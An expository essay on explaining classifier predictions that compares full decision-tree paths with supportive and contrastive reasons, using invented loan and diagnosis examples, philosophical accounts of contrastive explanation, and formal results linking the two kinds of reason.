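# Contrastive and supportive explanations of classifier predictions: short reasons compared with full decision paths

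## Classifiers, decision paths and kinds of reason

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", or "approve" and "refuse". The input is a list of features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's temperature or an applicant's income. People affected by a prediction often want a reason for it, and there are several kinds. An explanation can list every test the model ran, give a few facts that were enough to settle the result, or identify what separates this result from a different one. Many researchers favour the last kind, partly because it tends to be short.

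Short reasons and full decision paths are easiest to compare in a decision tree, a classifier made entirely of simple tests. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes the form that is still standard. Each leaf of the tree is labelled with a class, and every other node holds a test on a feature, with one branch for each outcome. The tree classifies a case by running the test at the top node (the root), following the matching branch and repeating until it reaches a leaf. The sequence of tests along the way is the decision path, which need not include every feature. Quinlan's example classifies Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and an overcast morning reaches its leaf after the outlook test alone.

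### One refused loan, three explanations

Here is a small invented tree for loan applications.

1. Does the applicant earn at least $30,000 a year? If not, refuse. If so, go to test 2.
2. Has the applicant held the same job for at least a year? If not, refuse. If so, go to test 3.
3. Does the applicant already owe more than $20,000? If so, go to test 4. If not, go to test 5.
4. Does the applicant have a guarantor, someone who will repay if the borrower does not? If so, approve. If not, refuse.
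5. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

Dana earns $42,000, has held her job for three years, owes $26,000, has no guarantor and has missed no payments. She passes the first two tests, goes from test 3 to test 4 because of her debt, and reaches "refuse" without taking test 5.

The bank could read her the full path: "You earn at least $30,000 and have been in your job for more than a year, but you owe more than $20,000 and have no guarantor, so we refused the loan." This explains how the model reached its result.

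It could instead give a supportive reason: "You owe more than $20,000 and have no guarantor, and that is enough for a refusal whatever else is on your form." This leaves out Dana's income and time in the job, which counted in her favour, because failing either test would also have led to a refusal. A supportive reason explains why she got this result by stating what was enough to produce it.

Or it could give a contrastive reason: "We refused the loan rather than approving it because you have no guarantor. If you had one and everything else were the same, we would have approved it." This reason explains why the loan was not approved. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) make the same distinction between answers to "Why?" and answers to "Why not?" in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*.

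Dana's debt is a second contrastive reason. If she owed $20,000 or less, she would go to test 5 and pass it, because she has missed no payments. This reason depends on test 5, which is not on her path, so someone who knew only her path could not have told her that paying off $6,000 would get her the loan.

Sokol and Flach (2018), in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, generate explanations of this kind from trees trained on real data, the German credit dataset. In one, an applicant learns that the loan would have been approved for a skilled employee instead of an unskilled resident. Their method counts the feature changes that separate the leaves of a tree and looks for the shortest statement of changes that would lead to a different class.

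### Why the path became the explanation

Quinlan wrote for people building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Interviewing specialists produced a few rules a day, and a complex task could need thousands. Growing a decision tree from past cases looked likely to be much faster.

Expert systems already explained their conclusions by showing the rules behind them. In MYCIN, a medical program that identified the bacteria causing an infection, a doctor could type WHY to learn why a piece of information was needed. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that printing the rules can be enough to explain a program's action if they adequately show why it occurred.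 Almost all commercial expert-system software later adopted this method of explanation by trace.

A path through a tree can be read as such a rule, with the conditions along the path implying a class. People therefore came to treat the path as the explanation, and Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac (2020), in *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees*, still called this the "commonly accepted approach". But people also asked "why not?" from the start. Scott and colleagues include "why it failed to make a certain decision" among the questions an expert system should be able to answer, and MYCIN answered it by reporting what had blocked the rules that would have led to that decision.

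Decision trees have a reputation for being interpretable because the path to a prediction serves as its explanation. As Izza and colleagues describe the reasoning, good trees are shallow, so a path mentions far fewer features than the data contain, which makes the explanation short enough for people to follow. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+," but gave them only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which pool the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

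Breiman supports that A+ with an anecdote. In the late 1970s he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One split singled out a district he calls District N, where cases took longer. As the judges left, Breiman heard one tell another that he had known those guys were dragging their feet. The judge had read one node of a large model and found something he already believed. This is some evidence that people can easily pick individual splits out of a tree, but it is hardly evidence that anyone in the room could follow a path, let alone the whole tree.

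Researchers have doubted that decision trees are easy to understand almost since the trees were introduced. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, published the same year as his paper on growing them, Quinlan (1986) warned that trees are often so complex that experts cannot understand them, and questioned whether such structures count as knowledge. Cendrowska (1987) added that expert systems built on trees often require users to supply irrelevant information. Sokol and Flach go furthest, denying that a long conjunction of conditions is an explanation, because it does not help attribute the decision to some of the conditions rather than others. Izza and colleagues object instead that even a short path can include tests the prediction did not need, as Dana's does.

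### One prediction or the whole model

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing local explanations, which account for the prediction in one case, with global explanations, which account for the model's logic across all cases. All three of Dana's explanations are local. The global explanation of the loan tree is the list of five tests, which is short enough to print.

A decision tree's size can grow much faster than the length of its paths. A full tree ten levels deep, with yes-or-no tests, has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but each applicant faces only ten tests. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. Because a tree's size and path length can grow at such different rates, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for each quantity. Being a tree guarantees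 neither, and a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who call trees interpretable now tend to add limits on the trees' complexity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its standard trees simulatable by capping their depth, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) ties interpretability to limits on the number of features, nodes and levels.

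People who receive explanations seem to want the local kind, at least at first. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-specialists, participants saw a tree with only two features and two layers. One thought it unnecessary on the first screen because it looked like a program running. Another wanted only a mark showing "my own position" on the branch. These are individual remarks, not a measured preference, but they concern a tree much smaller than Dana's.

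### Faithful or merely persuasive

If the bank had told Dana that it refused her because she had recently moved house, the explanation would have been false, because the tree has no test for that. She might well have accepted it anyway, since lenders do worry about such things.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge relies on a convincing but false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. Recent work on language models gives this concern some support. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's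 explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

All three of Dana's explanations are true of the tree, but whether they are equally faithful depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means the steps the model ran, the path is the most faithful, because it records those steps, while the supportive reason leaves out two of the tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more behavioural standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that standard, the supportive reason does better than the path. If each applicant is reduced to five yes-or-no answers, there are 32 possible applicants. Dana's path fixes four answers, so it settles the outcome for two applicants, while her supportive reason fixes two answers and settles the outcome for eight. Her contrastive reason, given the rest of her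 form, adds only one new case, Dana with a guarantor, but that case has the opposite outcome and neither of the other explanations covers it.

Shortening an explanation can also make it inaccurate. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the reader. Herman counts simplification among the most common persuasive treatments, and gives the example of a researcher who makes a 40-level explanatory tree readable by removing everything below level 10. The cut tree may give different answers from the original. Dropping income from Dana's explanation does not create this problem, because what remains still guarantees the refusal. A reader who sees only the shortened explanation cannot tell which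 kind of shortening produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. An experiment showing that an explanation helps people is therefore no evidence that it is faithful, and even an explanation proven faithful may not help them.

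### Four claims in one

Short explanations and contrastive explanations are usually recommended together. *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, holds that people prefer explanations that give only one or two causes and contrast what happened with a situation in which it would not have happened. On this view, someone refused a loan wants to know what would have to change, not every factor for and against. The chapter makes an exception for people who need the complete account because they are debugging a model or have a legal duty to list every influence. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that contrastive explanations are easier to take in because they address the gap in the listener's knowledge and are shorter, and that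 people therefore learn more from them than from a list of all the factors.

At least four claims are packed in there, and they need different evidence.

- **People ask contrastive questions.** This is a claim about what people mean by "why", and it belongs to philosophy and psychology. It could be true even if every good answer were long.
- **Contrastive reasons are shorter.** This is a claim about classifiers, open to proof or to counting, and it does not hold for every applicant. Take Luis, who earns $22,000, started his job four months ago, owes $26,000, has no guarantor and has missed no payments. His path is one test long, and his low income is a complete supportive reason. To turn his refusal into an approval, three things have to change: his income, his time in the job, and either his debt or his lack of a guarantor.
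- **People prefer shorter reasons.** Ratings and choices can test this one, provided that the short and long versions are otherwise alike. Comparing a short contrastive reason with a long path changes two things at once.
- **Such reasons improve understanding or decisions.** Only measured performance bears on this, such as predicting what the model will do next, spotting its mistakes or making better choices. Liking an explanation is a different outcome. The setting may matter too: *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which assessed contrastive and selective explanations as separate strategies, found the contrastive ones less effective when time was short.

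## Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

Philosophers took up contrast because every event has too many causes to list. David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, gives the example of a car crash in which the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these helped to cause the crash and has causes of its own, so the full causal history includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Nobody can give all of it, so people need a way to indicate which part they want, such as adding "rather than" to the question.

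Lewis gives the example of his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That liking helped to cause the trip, but it is the wrong answer because it would equally have helped to cause a trip to Oxford. On Lewis's view, someone who asks a contrastive question wants to know where the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had.

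### Lipton's Difference Condition

Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, also treats explaining as giving causes. (He is not Zachary Lipton, who wrote about simulatability.) He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Under his Difference Condition, an answer to "why this fact rather than that foil?" must name a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

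Suppose Smith develops paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his illness, but it doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones did not.

Lewis's test is too easy to pass, as Lipton argues in his later paper *Making a Difference*. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still have helped cause his trip to Melbourne, and it would not have helped cause a trip to Oxford, so it would pass the test. But it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. The Difference Condition rules out this explanation because Oxford's invitation corresponds to Monash's.

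Lipton also denies that we can explain a contrast by explaining the fact and noting that it excluded the foil. Johnson may have beaten Christie in a race because it was held at high altitude, where Johnson does particularly well and Christie does not. The altitude does not explain why Johnson beat Williams, another high-altitude specialist, even though his win excluded them both. The same mistake is tempting with classifiers because they assign exactly one class, so explaining that class can seem to explain why the others were excluded.

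Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, so a foil need not be incompatible with the fact. Lipton thinks we often use such foils to ask indirectly about one person. Ideally we would compare Smith with a Smith who had stayed healthy, but no such man exists, so we use Jones instead. Choosing Jones also holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed.

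Dana, whom the bank refused because she owes $26,000 and has no guarantor, could compare herself with her neighbours in the same way. Suppose the bank approved two of them, both with Dana's income, time in the job and clean payment record. The first owes $26,000 but has a guarantor, and the second has no guarantor but owes only $5,000. If Dana asks why the bank refused her rather than the first neighbour, the answer is her lack of a guarantor. If she asks about the second, the answer is her debt.

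Lipton admits that his condition is incomplete. It does not define what counts as "corresponding" or specify what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways at once. The first problem is easy to solve for a classifier, because every applicant fills in the same form, and answers to the same question correspond. The second problem remains, because two real applicants usually differ on many features, some of which push the prediction in opposite directions.

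### The argument for contrastive explanations of predictions

Tim Miller brought these ideas to people who build AI systems in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. As Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) note in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, he thought contrast was perhaps the most important lesson from the social sciences for this work. He treated contrast as separate from another finding, that people select a few causes from many. The two are easy to confuse because naming a foil is one way of selecting causes.

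The case for contrast can be set out in four steps.

1. When people ask why, they have a foil in mind.
2. The foil cancels the causes that both outcomes share.
3. What remains is easier to give and to grasp than the full set of causes.
4. Explanations of a classifier's predictions should therefore be contrastive.

### Do people always have a foil in mind?

Neither Lipton nor Lewis thinks that all why-questions are contrastive. Lipton writes that many are, and Lewis treats plain why-questions as a separate kind, partly because he needs them for chance events. Suppose a bank settles borderline applications by lottery. It can explain how Dana came to be in the lottery, but not why she lost rather than won, because the history behind her loss would have been the same if she had won.

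Some experimental evidence suggests that people supply a foil unprompted. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2017 study in which Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked people to explain why an item belonged to a category, a task close to explaining a classifier's prediction. They found that people's explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested whether people's explanations are closer to contrastive ones. They used four English text datasets. SST2 contains film reviews and DynaSent contains sentences, both labelled for positive or negative sentiment, with an additional neutral label in DynaSent. BIOS contains biographies of people in five medical occupations, and DBPedia Animals contains Wikipedia abstracts about eight classes of animal.

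Their new human data came from 100 of the biographies. In the plain setting, crowd workers marked the words that showed why the person was, for example, a nurse. In the contrastive setting, they marked the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each setting.

The contrastive markings averaged four words, compared with eight in the other setting. But people in different settings agreed about as well as people in the same setting did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 between the two settings. It was highest for dentists, whose biographies contain giveaway words such as "dental", and lowest for physicians, whose biographies often have no such word.

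The team also trained nine language models to classify the texts and calculated which words contributed most to each prediction. Plain explanations used the model's score for the predicted class, and contrastive ones used the difference between that score and the foil's. On the biographies, both kinds of model explanation matched the human markings about equally well, with kappa differing by at most 0.06. On the sentiment data, the two kinds were almost identical, perhaps because evidence for one of two classes is also evidence against the other. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

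The agreement figures are weaker support for this than they look. Two people can have a kappa well within the reported range even when one marks only half the words the other does. For example, if one person marks eight words in a 60-word biography and another marks four of those eight, their kappa is about 0.63. In one surgeon's biography, people marked "medical degree" in the plain setting but left it out in the contrastive one. If the foil was a physician, a contrastive explanation should leave it out, because a physician would have a medical degree too.

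The shorter markings don't clearly support the other side either, because the settings differed in more than the question asked. Both sets of guidelines told people to mark every relevant word, but only the contrastive guidelines also told them to leave out words that fitted the foil. The team also ran a pilot round for the contrastive annotators and excluded those who agreed poorly with the others.

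The plain setting probably involved contrast too. Its guidelines listed all five occupations, so anyone explaining why a person was a nurse knew that the alternatives were psychologist, physician, surgeon and dentist. If people do supply their own foils, they had four to choose from, and their answers would overlap with the explicitly contrastive ones. The study is decent evidence that stating a foil makes little difference to where people look in a five-class task, but much weaker evidence that they were thinking without one. Eberle and colleagues expect that results could differ with hundreds of closely related classes.

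### What highlighted words leave out

People who explain a decision by highlighting text can mark only words that are there, but someone might decide that a biography describes a nurse rather than a physician because it never mentions medical school. If Dana had applied by letter instead of filling in a form, the letter might have had no words to highlight for her lack of a guarantor. Highlighting also cannot show how two facts combine, or what would have to replace a word to change the answer.

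The annotators could already see the correct occupation, so they were justifying an answer. Eberle and colleagues caution that such markings show how people rationalise a decision after the fact, not how they would reach it. The annotators also were not puzzled by the answer, whereas someone who asks "why?" often is.

The marked words are also evidence of a person's occupation, not causes of it. For example, the word "nursing" in a biography does not make its subject a nurse. Lewis and Lipton wrote about causes, so their accounts apply to this task only by analogy. They apply more directly to the classifier, because the words in the biography do cause its output.

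### When nobody states the foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg use the story to show what happens when two people have different foils in mind. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, gives another example. If someone asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945, and means rather than on North Korea in 1951, a good answer might be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

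Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 people in the United States to find out how people infer a foil. Each read 15 short scenes, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. About 50 participants chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Across the scenarios, the alternatives included a different action, a different person doing it and nothing happening.

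The other participants judged the alternatives without seeing the why-question. One group read only the start of the scene and chose what could happen next. Another learned what happened and chose the alternative closest to it. A third also learned what happened, but chose what could have happened instead.

This last judgment, which the researchers call hindsight expectation, best predicted the foil. Across all 45 options, the share of people who chose an option as the foil correlated at 0.82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people had expected beforehand. Hindsight and prior expectation are hard to separate because they were highly correlated with each other, at 0.86. But in a second analysis, which used individual choices, hindsight predicted the foil much better than treating the three options as equally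 likely, while prior expectation did worse.

Besch and Gerstenberg think this is because learning what happened changes which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the window scene, Frank wants cooler air, so before anything happens a reader might expect him to act. Once readers learn that Sally opened the window, they would naturally ask why she did not turn on the air conditioning, which would have worked better.

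They then gave the same task to four language models, running each scene 50 times for each type of question. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in six and Qwen2.5-7B in five, the average expected from random guessing. The models' choices of foil were also not reliably connected to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. All four models are weaker than today's best and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the foil.

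Even when a classifier can only answer "approve" or "refuse", a person asking about a refusal may have different comparisons in mind. Dana might be asking why the bank refused her when it approved her neighbour, or when it approved her last year. "Because you have no guarantor" is a good answer to the first question if the neighbour had one, but otherwise it answers a question she didn't ask.

With more than two classes, someone also has to choose the foil class. One option, which Eberle and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, is the class the model ranked second. But the person may have expected a different class, in which case they would get an accurate explanation of a contrast they did not have in mind.

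### How the reason changes with the foil

Here is an invented program that sorts patients into three classes.

1. Does the patient have a runny nose? If not, "well". If so, go to test 2.
2. Does the patient have itchy eyes? If so, "hay fever". If not, "cold".

Omar has a runny nose but no itchy eyes, so the program predicts a cold. Ana has neither symptom, so it predicts that she is well. The contrastive reason for each prediction depends on the foil, which is the alternative it is compared with.

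| Patient | Prediction | Foil | Contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Cold | Well | Runny nose |
| Omar | Cold | Hay fever | No itchy eyes |
| Ana | Well | Cold | No runny nose |
| Ana | Well | Hay fever | No runny nose, no itchy eyes |

In Omar's case, the foil determines which feature explains the prediction, as the argument for contrast holds. His runny nose explains why the program predicted a cold rather than "well", but not why it predicted a cold rather than hay fever, because the program requires a runny nose for both illnesses. His decision path has two tests, while each of his contrastive reasons has one feature.

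Ana's path has only one test, and her lack of a runny nose settles the prediction. Yet explaining why the program did not predict hay fever takes two features, one of which it never checked. A foil removes the conditions shared by both outcomes from the explanation, but it can also add conditions that only the foil requires.

Lipton's account differs from the one used for classifiers. His Difference Condition requires a cause of what happened, and Ana's lack of itchy eyes played no part in the prediction that she was well. Her lack of a runny nose would satisfy the condition on its own. A contrastive reason for a classifier has to include everything that must change to reach the foil, which can be more than Lipton requires. The same is true for Luis, the low-income applicant who would need three changes to get his loan. Under Lipton's account, the bank could cite his income alone, so the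 account cannot be used to show that contrastive reasons in the classifier sense are short.

### Easier to give, easier to grasp

Lipton says that contrast offers "sufficiency on the cheap" compared with the Deductive-Nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Such a deduction shows that the event had to happen, but it is very hard to produce for anything as messy as Lewis's trip to Melbourne. A contrastive explanation needs to supply only the difference between fact and foil, and can leave everything they share in the background.

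For a decision tree, a computer can instantly print a fully sufficient reason, because the tests on the input's path, together with the tree, guarantee the prediction. A contrastive reason may take more work to find, because it can depend on a test the input never reached, as with Dana's debt.

Lipton's other argument applies better to classifiers. If his car is belching black smoke, a complete deduction of the smoke may not help him fix it, because many of the causes of the smoke also keep the car running, and removing one of those might stop the engine. It would help him more to learn why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Dana's full path has the same defect, because it includes her income and her time in the job, and no change to either would get her the loan.

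Neither philosopher tested whether people find the contrastive version easier to grasp, which is a psychological question. Lewis lists several ways an explanation can fail its audience. It can contain more than they can handle, repeat what they already know, or focus on a part of the causal history that does not interest them. A known foil mainly helps with the last of these. The amount of information is a separate matter, as Ana's case shows.

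### From the question to the recommendation

Even if people ask contrastive questions, we must also assume that an explanation should answer the question asked before we can conclude that explanations should be contrastive. Hilton makes a version of this assumption. He treats explanations as part of a conversation, so they should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. An answer that ignores the questioner's foil, like Sutton's, may be true but irrelevant.

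This justifies giving a contrastive explanation to someone who has asked a contrastive question and whose foil is known. The justification is much weaker when a bank has to write its refusal letters before anyone has asked a question, and it doesn't apply to people with other questions. Suppose an auditor suspects the bank of turning away people who have recently changed jobs. Dana's contrastive reasons wouldn't help, because she passed the employment test and would still need to pass it to get the loan. Her full path would show the auditor that the test exists.

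## Supportive and contrastive reasons defined exactly

Comparing the lengths of supportive and contrastive reasons requires exact definitions of both. Izza and colleagues use the standard definitions, which apply to any classifier, not just decision trees.

Let v be the case to explain, and vᵢ its value for feature i. Let κ(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, and c the class it assigned to v. For Dana, v is her application form and c is "refuse".

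### What guarantees the prediction

A set of features S is sufficient for the prediction when:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = c

In words, every input that matches the case on the features in S gets the same prediction as the case. A supportive reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Dana's debt and her lack of a guarantor form such a set. Neither is sufficient alone, because some applicants with her debt have a guarantor and get the loan, and some without a guarantor owe little and get it.

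### What could change it

A set of features C can flip the prediction when:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and κ(x) ≠ c

A set of features C can flip the prediction if at least one input matches the case on every feature outside C and gets a different prediction. A contrastive reason is a set that can flip the prediction but no longer can if any one of its features is removed. Dana has two contrastive reasons, each with a single feature. One is her debt, and the other is her lack of a guarantor.

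A supportive reason guarantees the prediction because the first formula covers every input. The second formula requires only one input, so a contrastive reason shows that some change to the features it names would change the prediction, but not that every change would. For example, Dana would get the loan with some lower debt, but not with a debt of $25,000.

Both formulas cover all combinations of feature values, including ones that no real case could have. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) allows hard constraints on the inputs, such as that a man cannot be pregnant. When impossible inputs are excluded, a supportive reason has to guarantee the prediction for fewer inputs, so it may need fewer features. Excluding them also rules out some changes that could have flipped the prediction, so a short contrastive reason may no longer be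 valid, leaving only longer ones.

### Smallest does not mean shortest

Researchers usually describe both kinds of reason as "smallest" sets, meaning only that no feature can be removed if the set is to remain a reason. A shorter reason may still exist. Luis, the applicant with a low income, a new job, a $26,000 debt and no guarantor, has three supportive reasons, each enough for a refusal: his income, his time in the job, and his debt together with his lack of a guarantor. The last has two features but still meets the definition, because neither feature is sufficient without the other.

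This meaning of "smallest" is easy to check. Adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so a program only has to try removing one feature at a time. It can also find a supportive reason this way, by starting with all the features and dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the prediction. For Luis, the result depends on the order. A program that tries to drop his income and his time in the job first can drop both, and ends with his debt and his lack of a guarantor. A program that tries his income and his time in the job last ends with just one of them.

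*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) addresses the separate problem of finding the shortest possible reasons, for a family of classifiers that includes decision trees. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for listing the shortest contrastive reasons, but shows that finding even one shortest supportive reason is computationally hard. Software that returns a supportive reason may therefore return a longer one than necessary.

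### A diagnosis without symptoms

Izza and colleagues work through a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. The part that matters here is:

1. Is the patient over 5 years old? If not, go to test 2. If so, go to test 3.
2. Does the patient have petechiae, which are tiny spots of bleeding under the skin? If so, predict the disease. If not, predict no disease.
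3. Does the patient have petechiae? If so, predict the disease. If not, go to test 4.
4. Does the patient have a stiff neck? If so, predict the disease. If not, go to test 5.
5. Is the patient vomiting? If so, predict the disease. If not, go to test 6.
6. Which zone is the patient in? For zone 0, predict the disease. For zone 1, predict no disease. For zone 2, run further tests, starting with seizures.

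For a patient over 5 in zone 0 who has no petechiae, no stiff neck and no vomiting, the decision path tests five features and ends in a prediction of the disease.

We find the supportive reason by varying one feature at a time. If the patient had petechiae, a stiff neck or vomiting, the tree would predict the disease sooner, so the explanation can drop all three. It must keep age, because the tree predicts no disease for a younger child without petechiae, and zone, because the prediction could change in zone 1. The supportive reason is therefore age over 5 and zone 0.

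The contrastive reasons come from comparing the patient with each path that ends in "no disease" and noting which features conflict. The path for young children without petechiae conflicts only on age, and the path for zone 1 conflicts only on zone. The remaining paths to "no disease" all go through zone 2, so they also conflict on zone and add no new reason. The contrastive reasons are therefore age alone and zone alone.

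Izza and colleagues find the supportive reason surprising because it includes no symptoms, yet is enough for a diagnosis of the most severe form of meningitis. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the tree. The full path obscures the problem by listing three absent symptoms beside age and zone, as if their absence had counted towards the diagnosis. The contrastive reasons do not show the problem clearly either, since a doctor who learns that the prediction would have been different in zone 1 might assume that it also depended on symptoms.

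### Each kind of reason determines the other

Changing the patient's age alone can flip the prediction, so no set of features that leaves age free can guarantee the prediction. The same is true of zone. A supportive reason must therefore include both, and the two together are enough.

In general, a set S of features is sufficient if, with those features fixed, no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. Some combination does change it exactly when the features outside S include a whole contrastive reason, so that S shares no feature with that reason. So S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason.

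A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would break this property. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that the supportive reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, and vice versa. They built on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

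Now suppose the same patient is vomiting. Changing age alone can still flip the prediction, but changing zone alone cannot, because the tree predicts the disease at test 5, before testing zone. Flipping the prediction without changing age requires changing both vomiting and zone. The minimal hitting sets, and therefore the supportive reasons, are now age with vomiting and age with zone. Tracing the tree confirms both, although the second includes a feature that this patient's path does not test.

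A feature therefore appears in some supportive reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive reason. A feature that can flip the prediction by itself must appear in every supportive reason, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out.

Anyone with a complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other, so the two lists contain the same information about which features matter. But applicants usually get only one reason. The bank could give Dana and Luis the same supportive reason, because both owe $26,000 and have no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would get Dana the loan but would not help Luis, and neither could tell this from the reason they share.

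### When the contrastive reason is longer

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if at least one of x₁, x₂, …, xₘ is true, and all m are true for the input being explained. Any one of them is enough for "yes", so every supportive reason has one feature. The only contrastive reason has all m features, because all of them would have to change to get a "no".

A fraud filter might flag any payment that has at least one of 20 warning signs. If a payment has all 20, a supportive reason for the flag needs only one sign, but the contrastive reason lists all 20, because the filter would clear the payment only if every sign were removed. If a payment has none, the supportive reason for clearing it lists all 20 absent signs, while each contrastive reason names only one.

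By duality, a contrastive reason must share a feature with every supportive reason. If a prediction has many supportive reasons, no two of which share a feature, its contrastive reasons are long because they need at least one feature from each. Luis's three supportive reasons do not overlap, so he must change at least three features to get the loan.

One prediction can also have contrastive reasons of different lengths. Darwiche and Ji give the example of Luna, who applies to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The classifier admits her, and she has four supportive reasons:

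- exam, grades and hometown
- exam, work experience and hometown
- exam, earlier application and hometown
- grades, work experience and hometown

By duality, she also has four contrastive reasons:

- hometown
- exam and grades
- exam and work experience
- earlier application, grades and work experience

Three of these are shorter than her supportive reasons, and the last is the same length. The shortest means that Luna would have been rejected if she had come from a poorer town, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased. Liu and Lorini prove more generally that, for yes-or-no features, changing only protected features such as gender could alter a decision exactly when at least one contrastive reason consists entirely of protected features.

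To see how long reasons are in practice, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on six datasets and found every supportive and contrastive reason for every case. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small trees.

| Dataset | Features per supportive reason | Features per contrastive reason | Supportive reasons per case | Contrastive reasons per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.3 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
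| Lending | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 6.4 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| Compas | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| German credit | 7.5 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Spambase | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Contrastive reasons were shorter on average in all six datasets, and at most half as long in five of them. This is good evidence that cases like the fraud filter's 20 warning signs are not typical. However, the averages include every reason, and a user would probably see only one. They do not show how a case's shortest supportive reason compares with its shortest contrastive one. Contrastive reasons were also more numerous. The average applicant in the German credit data had about 67, so someone would have to choose which to give.

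### Naming a feature and giving a new value

A contrastive reason lists features, while a counterfactual explanation gives new values for them. For Dana's refusal, "your debt" is a contrastive reason, and "If you owed $15,000, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. The difference hardly matters for yes-or-no features, which have only one other value. It matters for the zone in the meningitis tree, because a doctor told only that a different zone could have changed the prediction would not know which one.

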